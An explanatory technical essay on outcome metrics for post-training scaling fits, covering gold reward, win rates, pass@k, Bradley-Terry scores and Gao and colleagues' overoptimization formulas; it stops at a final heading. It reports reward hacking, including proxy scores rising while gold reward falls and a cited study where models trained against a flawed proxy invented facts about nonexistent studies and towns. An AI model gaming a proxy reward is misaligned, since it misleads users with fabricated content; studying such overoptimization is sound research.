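# Choosing the outcome metric for post-training scaling fits

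## What a post-training scaling fit predicts, and the four quantities it can be fitted to

A post-training scaling fit is a curve that predicts how a language model's results change as more compute, data or optimization goes into post-training. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and post-training is all the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked demonstrations. In preference optimization, it shifts towards the kind of answer people choose when comparing two. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, which may come from a learned scorer or from a program such as a unit test. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide built around failed training runs, describes these stages as teaching form, taste and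 judgment.

Researchers want such a curve because the runs are expensive, and without the curve they might learn only at the end of a run that another method would have overtaken theirs halfway through. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a single study of how RL scales, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour).

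### The parts of a fit

In the longest run in that study, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The horizontal axis shows the resource, GPU-hours, and the vertical axis shows the outcome metric, the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems held out of training. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, which bends towards an asymptote, to the measurements between roughly 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours (the fitted range). They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because results climb quickly there and follow a different pattern. They then extended the curve from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours (the extrapolated range), kept training, and found that the new measurements fell close to it.

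A fit predicts only in the range it extrapolates to, so the length of that range matters. A doubling of compute is a short extrapolation. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extrapolated over as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, though for small agents playing two video games, not for language models. Other fits have no extrapolated range, so they only describe the data they were fitted to. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for example, fits six coefficients to 16 configurations and states that a close match to those 16 does not establish a general law.

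A step of RL includes both sampling answers from the model and updating its weights. Wolfe points out in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that some studies measure this compute, the horizontal axis of the fit, in arithmetic operations and others in GPU-hours, and that the conversion between the two depends on the software. The same amount of compute can also produce quite different results. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same model twice with the same number of tokens and operations, changing only how they divided the data among new tasks, new environments and repeated attempts. The final success rates differed by 14 percentage points. A curve fitted to compute alone therefore holds only for one way of allocating that compute.

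Some fits replace compute with KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. The estimate is an average over many answers produced by the trained model. Each answer contributes the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The unit is the nat. Zero means nothing has changed, and there is no general upper limit. At 5 nats, the trained model's answers are typically about 150 times as probable as they were at the start. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got clean trends by plotting against the square root of KL divergence. They advise against using it to compare optimization methods, because RL moves a model much further than picking the best of several sampled answers does for a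 similar gain.

### Why pretraining has a default metric and post-training has none

Pretraining scaling fits use held-out loss as their outcome metric, and the choice is rarely debated. Held-out loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each actual next token in text it has not trained on. Training minimizes this same quantity, and measuring it takes one pass over the text, with no judge or answer key. It also lets people compare models built years apart. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its base models on one fixed set of its own code. Using those figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers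 should adopt perplexity, the exponential of this loss, as a common measure.

Pretraining loss cannot track what post-training does to a model. Replying to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. It describes the model before RL begins, so it stays the same however long RL continues. It can still help in choosing which model to post-train. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss consistently reach higher accuracy after a given amount of RL.

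After supervised fine-tuning, one can measure loss again on held-out demonstrations, but it then measures how closely the model resembles the demonstrator. RL usually has no such loss to measure, only a designed reward, which may not rise evenly with skill. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards one point for each enemy destroyed and a bonus of ten for reaching the end of the level. Scoring 5 or 10 takes some ability to aim and dodge, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more. A plot of average score against compute reflects this unevenness, which comes from the game's scoring rules.

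Researchers have built substitute metrics. For example, He and colleagues treat the negative logarithm of the success rate as a loss. Hilton and colleagues express an agent's performance as the least compute needed to reach its score. Zheng and colleagues use ratings from simulated matches, which they found far easier to extrapolate than the average score. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that a scaling law needs a metric whose interpretation stays stable as the resource increases, and that scores on open-ended tasks lack this property. Most fits for language models, though, use one of the four quantities below.

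### Gold reward

Preference optimization often uses a proxy reward model, which is trained on human choices between pairs of answers. The language model is then trained to score highly on the proxy. This makes the proxy's score a poor outcome metric, since the language model can learn to raise it without giving better answers. Rewards computed by a program have the same weakness. Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

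Gold reward is the score from a separate, fixed reward model that stands in for true human preference. Gao and colleagues introduced it because human labels cost too much. The effects are small, so each point on the curve takes many judgments, and a fit takes many points. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models of various sizes on those labels. After that, training used only the proxy, but they could score answers with the gold model at every stage.

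The score can take any value, positive or negative. Only differences between reward scores are meaningful, so Gao and colleagues set zero at the average score of the starting model and made the unit one standard deviation of the gold scores. Measuring the score takes little compute, since the gold model runs only once per answer. But anyone fitting to it has to assume that the gold model is a good stand-in for people.

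### Win rate and the Bradley-Terry model

Win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons against a fixed opponent that a judge awards to the model. It runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning the two are evenly matched. The opponent is normally another model, or an earlier version of the same one, whose answers can be stored and reused, so each comparison needs only one new answer and one verdict. The judge can be a person or a language model, and human verdicts are by far the more expensive. Zheng and colleagues needed no judge because the higher score wins in their games, and a tie counts as half a win for each side.

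A win rate means nothing until one knows the opponent. The Bradley-Terry model removes some of that dependence by assuming that each contestant has a latent score, z, and that the log-odds of winning equal the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_A − z_B))

Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Given enough results among enough contestants, one can estimate the latent scores from win rates. Elo ratings, used in chess, are the same scores in a different unit, where each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. As with reward scores, only the differences matter, so researchers have to choose a zero point. Zheng and colleagues set it at the score of an agent that acts at random.

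A reward model trained on pairwise choices usually learns Bradley-Terry scores, so a win rate is roughly a difference in reward, mapped to a value between 0 and 1 by the logistic function. The match is only approximate because a gold reward measured in standard deviations is no longer in log-odds units.

### Pass rate and pass@k

Pass rate, or pass@1, is the average probability that a single attempt at a problem is correct. It is expressed as a share of attempts, from 0 to 1. A checker scores each attempt by comparing final answers or running tests, which usually takes little compute compared with generating the attempts. Khatri and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each of their 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps, or 16,000 attempts per point on the curve. In their standard set-up, the model generates 76,800 answers for training over the same 100 steps, so measurement adds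 about a fifth to the number of answers generated. Using too few samples is risky, since the ranking in one of Verma's evaluations changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

The sixteen attempts there serve only to steady an average. pass@16 is something else. pass@k is the average probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If an attempt at some problem succeeds with probability p, then the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, and so for that problem

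pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The benchmark's score is the average of this over all its problems. It also runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of problems solved at least once. The same checker can grade the attempts, but measuring the score directly takes at least k attempts at every problem. For pass@1024 on 1,000 problems, one data point requires more than a million attempts, 64 times as many as Khatri and colleagues used. Verma treats the choice between pass@1 and pass@k as one between reliability and capability. That is a fair description, but a user benefits from pass@k only if something can pick out the correct attempt.

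### One latent score, four columns

In this hypothetical example, a model has a latent score z that rises by exactly 2 with each tenfold increase in compute, from −4 to 4. All the problems are equally hard, and an attempt succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), as in a Bradley-Terry match between the model and the problem. The model also plays against a fixed opponent with z = 2.

| Compute | Latent score z | Pass rate | pass@16 | Win rate against z = 2 |
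|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | −4 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 10× | −2 | 0.119 | 0.87 | 0.018 |
| 100× | 0 | 0.500 | about 1.00 | 0.119 |
| 1,000× | 2 | 0.881 | about 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 10,000× | 4 | 0.982 | about 1.00 | 0.881 |

The latent score rises in a straight line, as would an ideal gold reward. A fitter with a limited budget may have to stop at 100×. By then pass@16 has risen from 0.25 to nearly 1, so anyone plotting it would conclude that further training is pointless. The win rate has grown about sevenfold at each step over the same three rows, so progress seems to be accelerating sharply. Extending that growth gives about 0.8 for the next value, when the true one is 0.5, and an impossible value above 1 for the one after. Pass rate also accelerates up to this point, then slows as it nears its ceiling. All these numbers are correct, and the model makes the same progress from each row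 to the next. The long-running debate over whether language models acquire abilities suddenly is partly about this effect.

The columns also differ in how well they distinguish models. At 1× compute the model wins about one comparison in 400, so a test with a few hundred comparisons might record no wins. From 100× upwards, pass@16 is practically the same for a model that fails half its attempts as for one that fails one in fifty.

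Results from games give some support for the straight line. Zheng and colleagues found that Elo rose by about 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one of their games and 224 in the other, and Hilton and colleagues cite similar regularities in board games. The illustration's rise of 2 is about 347 points on the usual Elo scale, which is steeper than in either of Zheng and colleagues' games. For language models, a straight line in z is an assumption that the fitter has to test.

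The assumption of equal difficulty is the less realistic of the two. It guarantees that whenever one column goes up, the others go up or stay at their ceiling. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so one metric can rise while another falls. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics and most often saw pass@1 rise while pass@1024 fell below its value before RL. Training can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves fairly often while it loses the rare successes on harder ones. On a planning task called BoxNet, one of their models improved on both metrics, from 3.8% to 9.9% on pass@1 and from 34.0% to 51.0% on pass@1024, while the other got worse on pass@1 and better on pass@1024. Converting one of these curves into the other requires knowing how the chances of success are distributed across the problems.

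### Forecasting, ranking or explaining

Which column to use depends on whether the fitter wants to forecast a quantity that matters in deployment, rank training methods, or understand a mechanism.

A forecast must ultimately predict the quantity that somebody cares about. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), for example, examines what score on a given benchmark a developer can expect after post-training, given a pretraining budget. If each user will get one answer, the relevant quantity is the pass rate, even though it has a ceiling. If a test suite will filter sixteen candidate programs, it is pass@16. Researchers can still fit a smoother quantity, but they then need a reliable way to convert its predictions back into the relevant one.

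Ranking methods requires less of the metric than predicting performance does. Khatri and colleagues state that their main goal was to find out which methods scale reliably, rather than to predict the performance of a fixed recipe. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) also describes RL fits as most useful for comparing design choices. For such comparisons, the metric needs to put the methods in the right order and leave visible gaps between them. Repeated runs are also needed to tell which gaps are real. Khatri and colleagues trained with one recipe three times and settled on an error margin of 0.02 for the fitted asymptote, so two methods with asymptotes of 0.60 and 0.61 are tied.

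Gao and colleagues had the third purpose. They wanted to know how far one can optimize against an imperfect proxy before true preference starts to fall, and why. No one deploys a gold reward, but it suited this question because it has no ceiling to flatten the curve, can fall as well as rise, and comes from a scorer that the policy is not trained against. They used KL divergence for the horizontal axis because they were asking about distance from the starting model, not compute. Their curves predict the score of one particular reward model, so using them to forecast what people will prefer requires separate evidence that people agree with that model.

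## Fitting the score of a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe how gold reward rises and then falls as a model is optimized against a proxy, one for picking the best of several answers and one for RL. Both estimate how far optimization can go before the answers get worse.

### The experiment step by step

The starting model, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, had already been trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. It generated pairs of answers to each prompt, and the researchers labeled the answer that the 6-billion-parameter gold model scored higher as the winner, however small the margin. They had also tried drawing the winner at random, with odds that depended on the gold scores, but the results were noisier. They used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons to train the proxies and the rest to test them. The proxies ranged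 from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller ones because they did little better than guessing.

They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. A larger n means stronger optimization. RL trains the model's weights using the proxy's score as the reward. Except in one set of experiments, the RL runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

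Best-of-n is convenient for curve fitting because a single pool of answers yields the whole curve. Suppose a model generates 1,000 answers to a prompt, and the proxy and gold reward models score each one. For any smaller n, an answer's proxy rank determines the probability that it has the highest proxy score among n answers drawn at random from the pool. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score at that n, with much less noise than averaging over repeated draws.

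### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the gold reward, which is zero at d = 0. The fitted forms are:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

RL: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Logarithms are natural. The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and may differ between proxies. In the best-of-n form, a is the initial gain per unit of distance, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

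The best-of-n curve, a·d − b·d², has slope a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). (The expression a/(2b) is the distance at which the maximum occurs, though one caption in the paper labels it the maximum score.) If a were 1 and b were 0.2, gold reward would peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, at 1.25 standard deviations above the start. The curve is symmetric around its peak, so the whole gain would be gone by d = 5.

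For RL the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak lies at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance. The curve falls more slowly after the peak than the best-of-n curve, returning to its starting level at 2.7 times the peak distance rather than twice. The peak is also hard to locate because it depends exponentially on a/b. A 10% error in a/b, from 3 to 3.3, moves the peak from about 55 nats of KL to about 99. The same error would shift a best-of-n peak by only 21% in KL.

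The RL form is wrong near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope but extrapolated substantially worse to larger distances. They also tried a power of d, which needs a third coefficient, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was close to logarithmic. They therefore kept log d. The infinite slope is a reason to drop the earliest points when reusing this form, as Khatri and colleagues did in their own fits.

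The coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, so the fit can predict the peak for a proxy that nobody has trained yet. In RL, the fits used the same value of a for every proxy size and changed only b. The size of the model being optimized mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

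The RL formula can also be used to estimate what retraining the proxy on fresh labels would achieve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the gains add up to the original curve plus b·d·log k. At the old peak, where the reward is b·d, four rounds would multiply the reward by about 2.4. That is a lot to expect from a calculation that assumes the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

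### KL for best-of-n, and a prediction made in advance

For RL, the researchers have to estimate KL from the model's outputs. For best-of-n they used a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the KL formula by ranking all the answers the starting model might give by proxy score and letting u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its density is 1. The best of n answers has density n·u^(n−1). The log of the ratio between the two densities is log n + (n − 1) log u, and KL is the average of this over best-of-n answers. For those answers log u averages −1/n, so KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

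The formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, at n = 1,000 and 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10 nats, at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve still fit. This was a true advance prediction because the data beyond 6 nats did not exist when they chose the form. The RL test was weaker because they chose the form by trying several on the RL data, although they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and then extended it.

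The extrapolation was shorter than it looks from the sample counts, because sixty times as many answers raised d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. Best-of-n can hardly go further. Reaching 25 nats, where the whole gain disappears in the example above, would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula gives an upper bound, not the exact value. In one of their examples, a model has two equally likely answers, so the KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, yet the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, which requires n² times the probability of the likeliest answer to be far below 1. At n = 60,000, every answer's probability must be far below about 3 in 10 billion. Long answers easily meet this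 condition, but one prompt in Gao and colleagues' examples is a riddle, and one of its sampled answers is "A sponge". For prompts like that, the true distance is shorter than the plotted one.

### What the units allow

Gao and colleagues express gold reward in standard deviations above the starting model's average. If one proxy produces a gain of 1.2 and another a gain of 0.6 under the same gold model, the first gain is twice as large. A gain of 1.2 under a different gold model may be larger or smaller than either.

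The position of the peak does not depend on the unit of the gold score. Doubling every score doubles both a and b and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the peak stays at the same d. Two gold models may still give peaks at different values of d, but then their scores for the answers differ by more than a change of unit.

"One standard deviation" needs a definition, because its size depends on which answers the researchers include. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outputs of three starting models and standardized against those. The zero point also needs a definition. If each model's zero is its own starting average, a large model that began with better answers and improved a little will look worse than a small one that began badly and improved more.

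If a study changes its gold model partway through, the scores from before and after the change are not on the same scale. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model for its smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for its larger ones, because the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. That is a sensible reason to switch, but the two sets of scores do not belong on one curve.

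Score differences within a single gold model may also be unreliable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry training can rank answers correctly within each of two groups while leaving the gap between the groups poorly determined. The argument is about proxies, but gold models are usually trained on comparisons too. If optimization moves a model from short paragraphs to long bulleted lists, the measured gain may depend heavily on the gap between those two groups.

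### Why the proxy's own score will not do

Gao and colleagues also tried to fit the proxy's score, but without satisfactory results. For best-of-n, the score is almost linear in d, but it curves enough that a linear fit does badly. When they applied the gold formulas to proxy scores and extrapolated, the predictions were consistently too low.

More seriously, a proxy score keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse. When the researchers fitted it with the best-of-n form, b was much lower than for gold reward, which puts the peak far from the starting policy. The table below continues the example with a = 1 and b = 0.2 for gold reward, alongside a hypothetical proxy curve with a = 1 and b = 0.02.

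| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 2.31 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.96 |

Going from 1,000 to 60,000 answers lowers the gold score but raises the proxy's score by more than a quarter. A fit to the last column would put the peak at 625 nats.

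Random error in the proxy cannot account for the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores then selects partly for good answers and partly for high noise, in proportion to the variances of the gold score and the noise. The gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does, but by less. If the variances are equal, it rises half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

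More recently, Wang and colleagues trained small models with RL for 600 steps against two proxies. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward. One proxy scored confident detail above honest uncertainty, and models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns on 97% to 100% of test questions.

### How preference data limits the gain

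Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. More data gave higher gold reward, but a and b did not follow a clean trend. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula that includes the number of comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

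Their reasoning starts from a simplified model in which every possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a fraction p of these answers are suitable. A policy chosen without any information about the rewards has an average gain of zero, so any gain has to come from using information from the comparisons to move away from that policy.

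The first limit on the gain comes from the KL divergence, K. For any positive t, a standard inequality caps the gain at K/t + tσ²/2. This cap is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The gain therefore cannot grow faster than the square root of KL, which is consistent with how gold reward first rises in the best-of-n formula. The cap also rules out the infinite slope of the RL formula, at least when rewards are normally distributed.

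The second limit comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other answers, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The largest of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the gain cannot exceed about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

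The lower of the two limits applies, and a policy can get close to it. With M comparisons, one can rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair, then choose the best suitable one. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large budgets this method falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about √2.

The formula implies that extra preference data helps very little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, a 40% increase for 500 times the data. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, while a larger one risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

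To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward it reached on 128 new prompts. They then fitted a + b·f(M), with four choices of f, to ten such peaks. The table gives R², the share of variation that each fit explains, for three of their ten settings.

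| Setting | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B proxy, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B proxy, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 4B proxy, exact labels, reweighted samples | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noisy setting, the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, and about a third differed from the exact labels. The reweighting in the last row mimics an ideal form of RL by giving more weight to sampled answers with high proxy scores, but no policy was trained with RL.

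These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for choosing between √(log M) and log M. The two forms are statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. They are hard to tell apart because their curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When matched at both ends, the curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The evidence for √(log M) comes from the two larger proxies with exact labels, where it fits better by a statistically significant margin, and from the theory. The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, which is only approximately true. The scores were skewed in four prompts that the researchers checked.

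The experiment also barely tests the switch between the two limits. The pools held 8,192 answers per prompt, which corresponds to 8.0 nats, and log M passes 8.0 at about 3,000 comparisons. If p were close to 1, distance would be the tighter limit over most of the range, and more data would have stopped helping. More data kept helping, which fits the theory if p is below about half a percent. That is plausible when the prompts are as varied as these, but the researchers did not measure p.

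### Whether a learned model can stand in for people

A gold reward model is a neural network trained on preferences, and it makes errors of its own. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make it much larger than the proxies, because human preferences are too complex for a limited network to capture. The difference in size reproduces the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup leaves out a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want. They also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another. If the gold model shares a proxy's errors, it will give high scores to answers that exploit them, and the curve will turn down too late or not at all.

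The best evidence that the rise and fall is real predates gold models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of summarizing models that optimized a reward model to different degrees, and asked people to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. This confirms the general shape with human judges, but on one task and with too few points to choose between formulas.

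The point where human preference peaks is harder to simulate. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of experiment with labels from people, from a varied pool of simulated annotators with 25% of its labels flipped at random, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. Performance rose and then fell with the first two but showed no fall with GPT-4, so a researcher relying on GPT-4 would have greatly overestimated how long optimization keeps helping. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). But its labels were more consistent than people's, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that the noise from human disagreement produces a worse proxy, which the model exploits sooner.

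Gao and colleagues used a gold model that was perfectly consistent. Their gold-score curves still fell because the proxies were smaller than the gold model and had limited data, but the fall might well come earlier with human labels. Agreement on individual pairs, the usual evidence for a gold model, would not reveal this difference.

Such agreement figures also tend to come from ordinary answers, whereas the curve depends on heavily optimized ones. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models whose scores had a correlation of 0.925. Three outside language-model judges agreed with the average on 85% to 87% of the pairs they decided. After training, however, the gold score did not reflect an improvement that the judges detected. One variant replaced the proxy's score with a gold-based one whenever two proxies disagreed strongly about an answer. The final gold reward was 1.67 with or without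 this change, but the change raised the judges' preference for the trained model over its starting point from 67% to 73%.

A gold model can also give high scores to answers that people would find tiresome. The one in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* was trained on Reddit votes on short stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. In one run that it scored highly, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A second, larger language model also compared two kinds of training, one of which the gold model had scored clearly higher. It agreed with the gold model in 42 of 80 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

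The decline does not always appear. Wang and colleagues saw none in best-of-n up to n = 256, and gold reward mostly levelled off under RL with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues' formulas have no plateau and always produce a peak when b is positive, so a peak beyond the last measurement may come from the formula alone.

The main argument for a synthetic standard is still the cost of human labels. Dubois and colleagues paid annotators $242 to estimate one model's win rate on 805 instructions, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. At that price, evaluating ten proxies at twenty levels of optimization would cost about $48,000. Aouad and colleagues scored about a million answers once with their gold model and reused those scores for every proxy and every value of n. A fixed gold model also allows experiments that are impossible with human annotators, such as repeating the whole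 study with the same preferences but noisier labels. Because the gold model that labeled the proxy's training data is fully known, researchers can attribute a divergence between gold and proxy scores in such a study to the proxy's departure from the gold model.

This supports using gold reward to study how overoptimization depends on proxy size, data and distance. Predicting where human preference will peak also requires some human labels, but not at every point on the curve. Measuring three win rates, one at the predicted peak and one on either side, would cost about $730 at Dubois and colleagues' prices. With errors of that size, these measurements could detect a fall of five or more percentage points after the peak, but not a fall of two.

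## Fitting win rates awarded by a judge

Many studies of preference optimization have no gold reward model and use win rates from a judge, usually a large language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fits such win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues found for gold reward under RL.

### The RL formula with win rates in place of gold reward

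The algorithms in their study learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without training a reward model first. For each answer, the algorithm takes the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. It subtracts the rejected answer's value from the preferred answer's and multiplies the difference by a coefficient β to get x. Training then lowers a loss, which is log(1 + e^−x) in direct preference optimization (DPO), (x − 1)² in identity preference optimization (IPO), and the larger of 1 − x and zero in sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point, so each β gives a different KL budget.

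Rafailov and colleagues trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of β for each algorithm and model size. Each trained model summarized 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared every summary with the one in the dataset, with the two shown in random order.

With all three algorithms, win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. Runs with large KL budgets were often at their best after only a quarter of the data. The researchers then fitted

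w(d) = d(a − b log d)

where w is the win rate and d is the square root of KL divergence. The typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d did about as well as the formula.

This supports using d, the square root of KL, as the measure of distance. A quadratic in KL contains only d² and d⁴ besides any constant, so it starts flat and cannot follow a steep early rise. But Gao and colleagues found a quadratic in d for best-of-n, so these results give no reason to prefer the logarithmic form to that one.

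The measurements were probably too noisy to distinguish a logarithmic curve from a quadratic one. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the win rate climbs by 25 points to its peak, logarithmic and quadratic curves with the same start and peak differ by 2.4 points at half the peak distance and 3.5 points at one and a half times that distance. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, so chance differences between runs add to the error. They reported no extrapolation to KL values outside the fit.

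Another problem is that Gao and colleagues' formula is zero at d = 0, because they set the starting model's reward to zero. Applied to win rates, the formula predicts that the starting model wins no comparisons, but the judge will prefer some of its summaries to those in the dataset. The formula that Rafailov and colleagues print has no constant term, and they do not explain whether they subtracted the starting win rate before fitting.

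A missing constant is easy to overlook because the formula rises so steeply near zero. For example, a model might start at 35% and peak at 60% at d = 4, or 16 nats. A curve fitted to that peak without a constant already reaches 36% at d = 1, so it looks wrong only if there are measurements closer to the start. The error is larger after the peak. At d = 8, this curve predicts 37%, while a curve that starts from 35% predicts 50%. At 2.7 times the peak distance, the two predict 0% and 35%. Measuring the starting model's win rate and adding it to the formula as a constant fixes the problem.

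### From win rate to latent score

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model with win rate w leads its opponent in latent score by log(w/(1 − w)), the log-odds of winning. Multiplying this lead by 400/log 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points.

| Win rate | Log-odds | Elo lead | Win rate after gaining another 100 Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 | 72.7% |
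| 90% | 2.20 | 382 | 94.1% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 512 | 97.1% |

Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% takes 70 Elo points, and raising it from 90% to 95% takes 130. A small gain in latent score, measured in log-odds, raises a win rate w by w(1 − w) times that gain, which is 0.25 times at 50% and about 0.05 times at 95%. A model whose latent score improves at a constant rate will therefore seem to slow to a fifth of its earlier pace as its win rate rises from 50% to 95%.

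Forecast errors shrink in the same way. Zheng and colleagues fitted Elo to the logarithm of compute in two games. At ten times the largest compute in the fit, the predictions were wrong by 41 and 45 Elo points. At a hundred times, both were about 80 points too high. They report this last error as 11 percentage points of win rate, because an agent with the predicted Elo would score about 61% against the actual agent. Against an opponent that the actual agent beats 95% of the time, the same error would be less than 2 points, so an error in win-rate points is hard to interpret without the win rate at which it occurred.

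The conversion also assumes more than a consistent ranking. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then requires A to beat C 77.8% of the time, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5). A real judge might prefer A to C more or less often than that. Data from a single opponent can't test this assumption, because any win rate converts to some lead.

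### Averaging over prompts breaks the conversion

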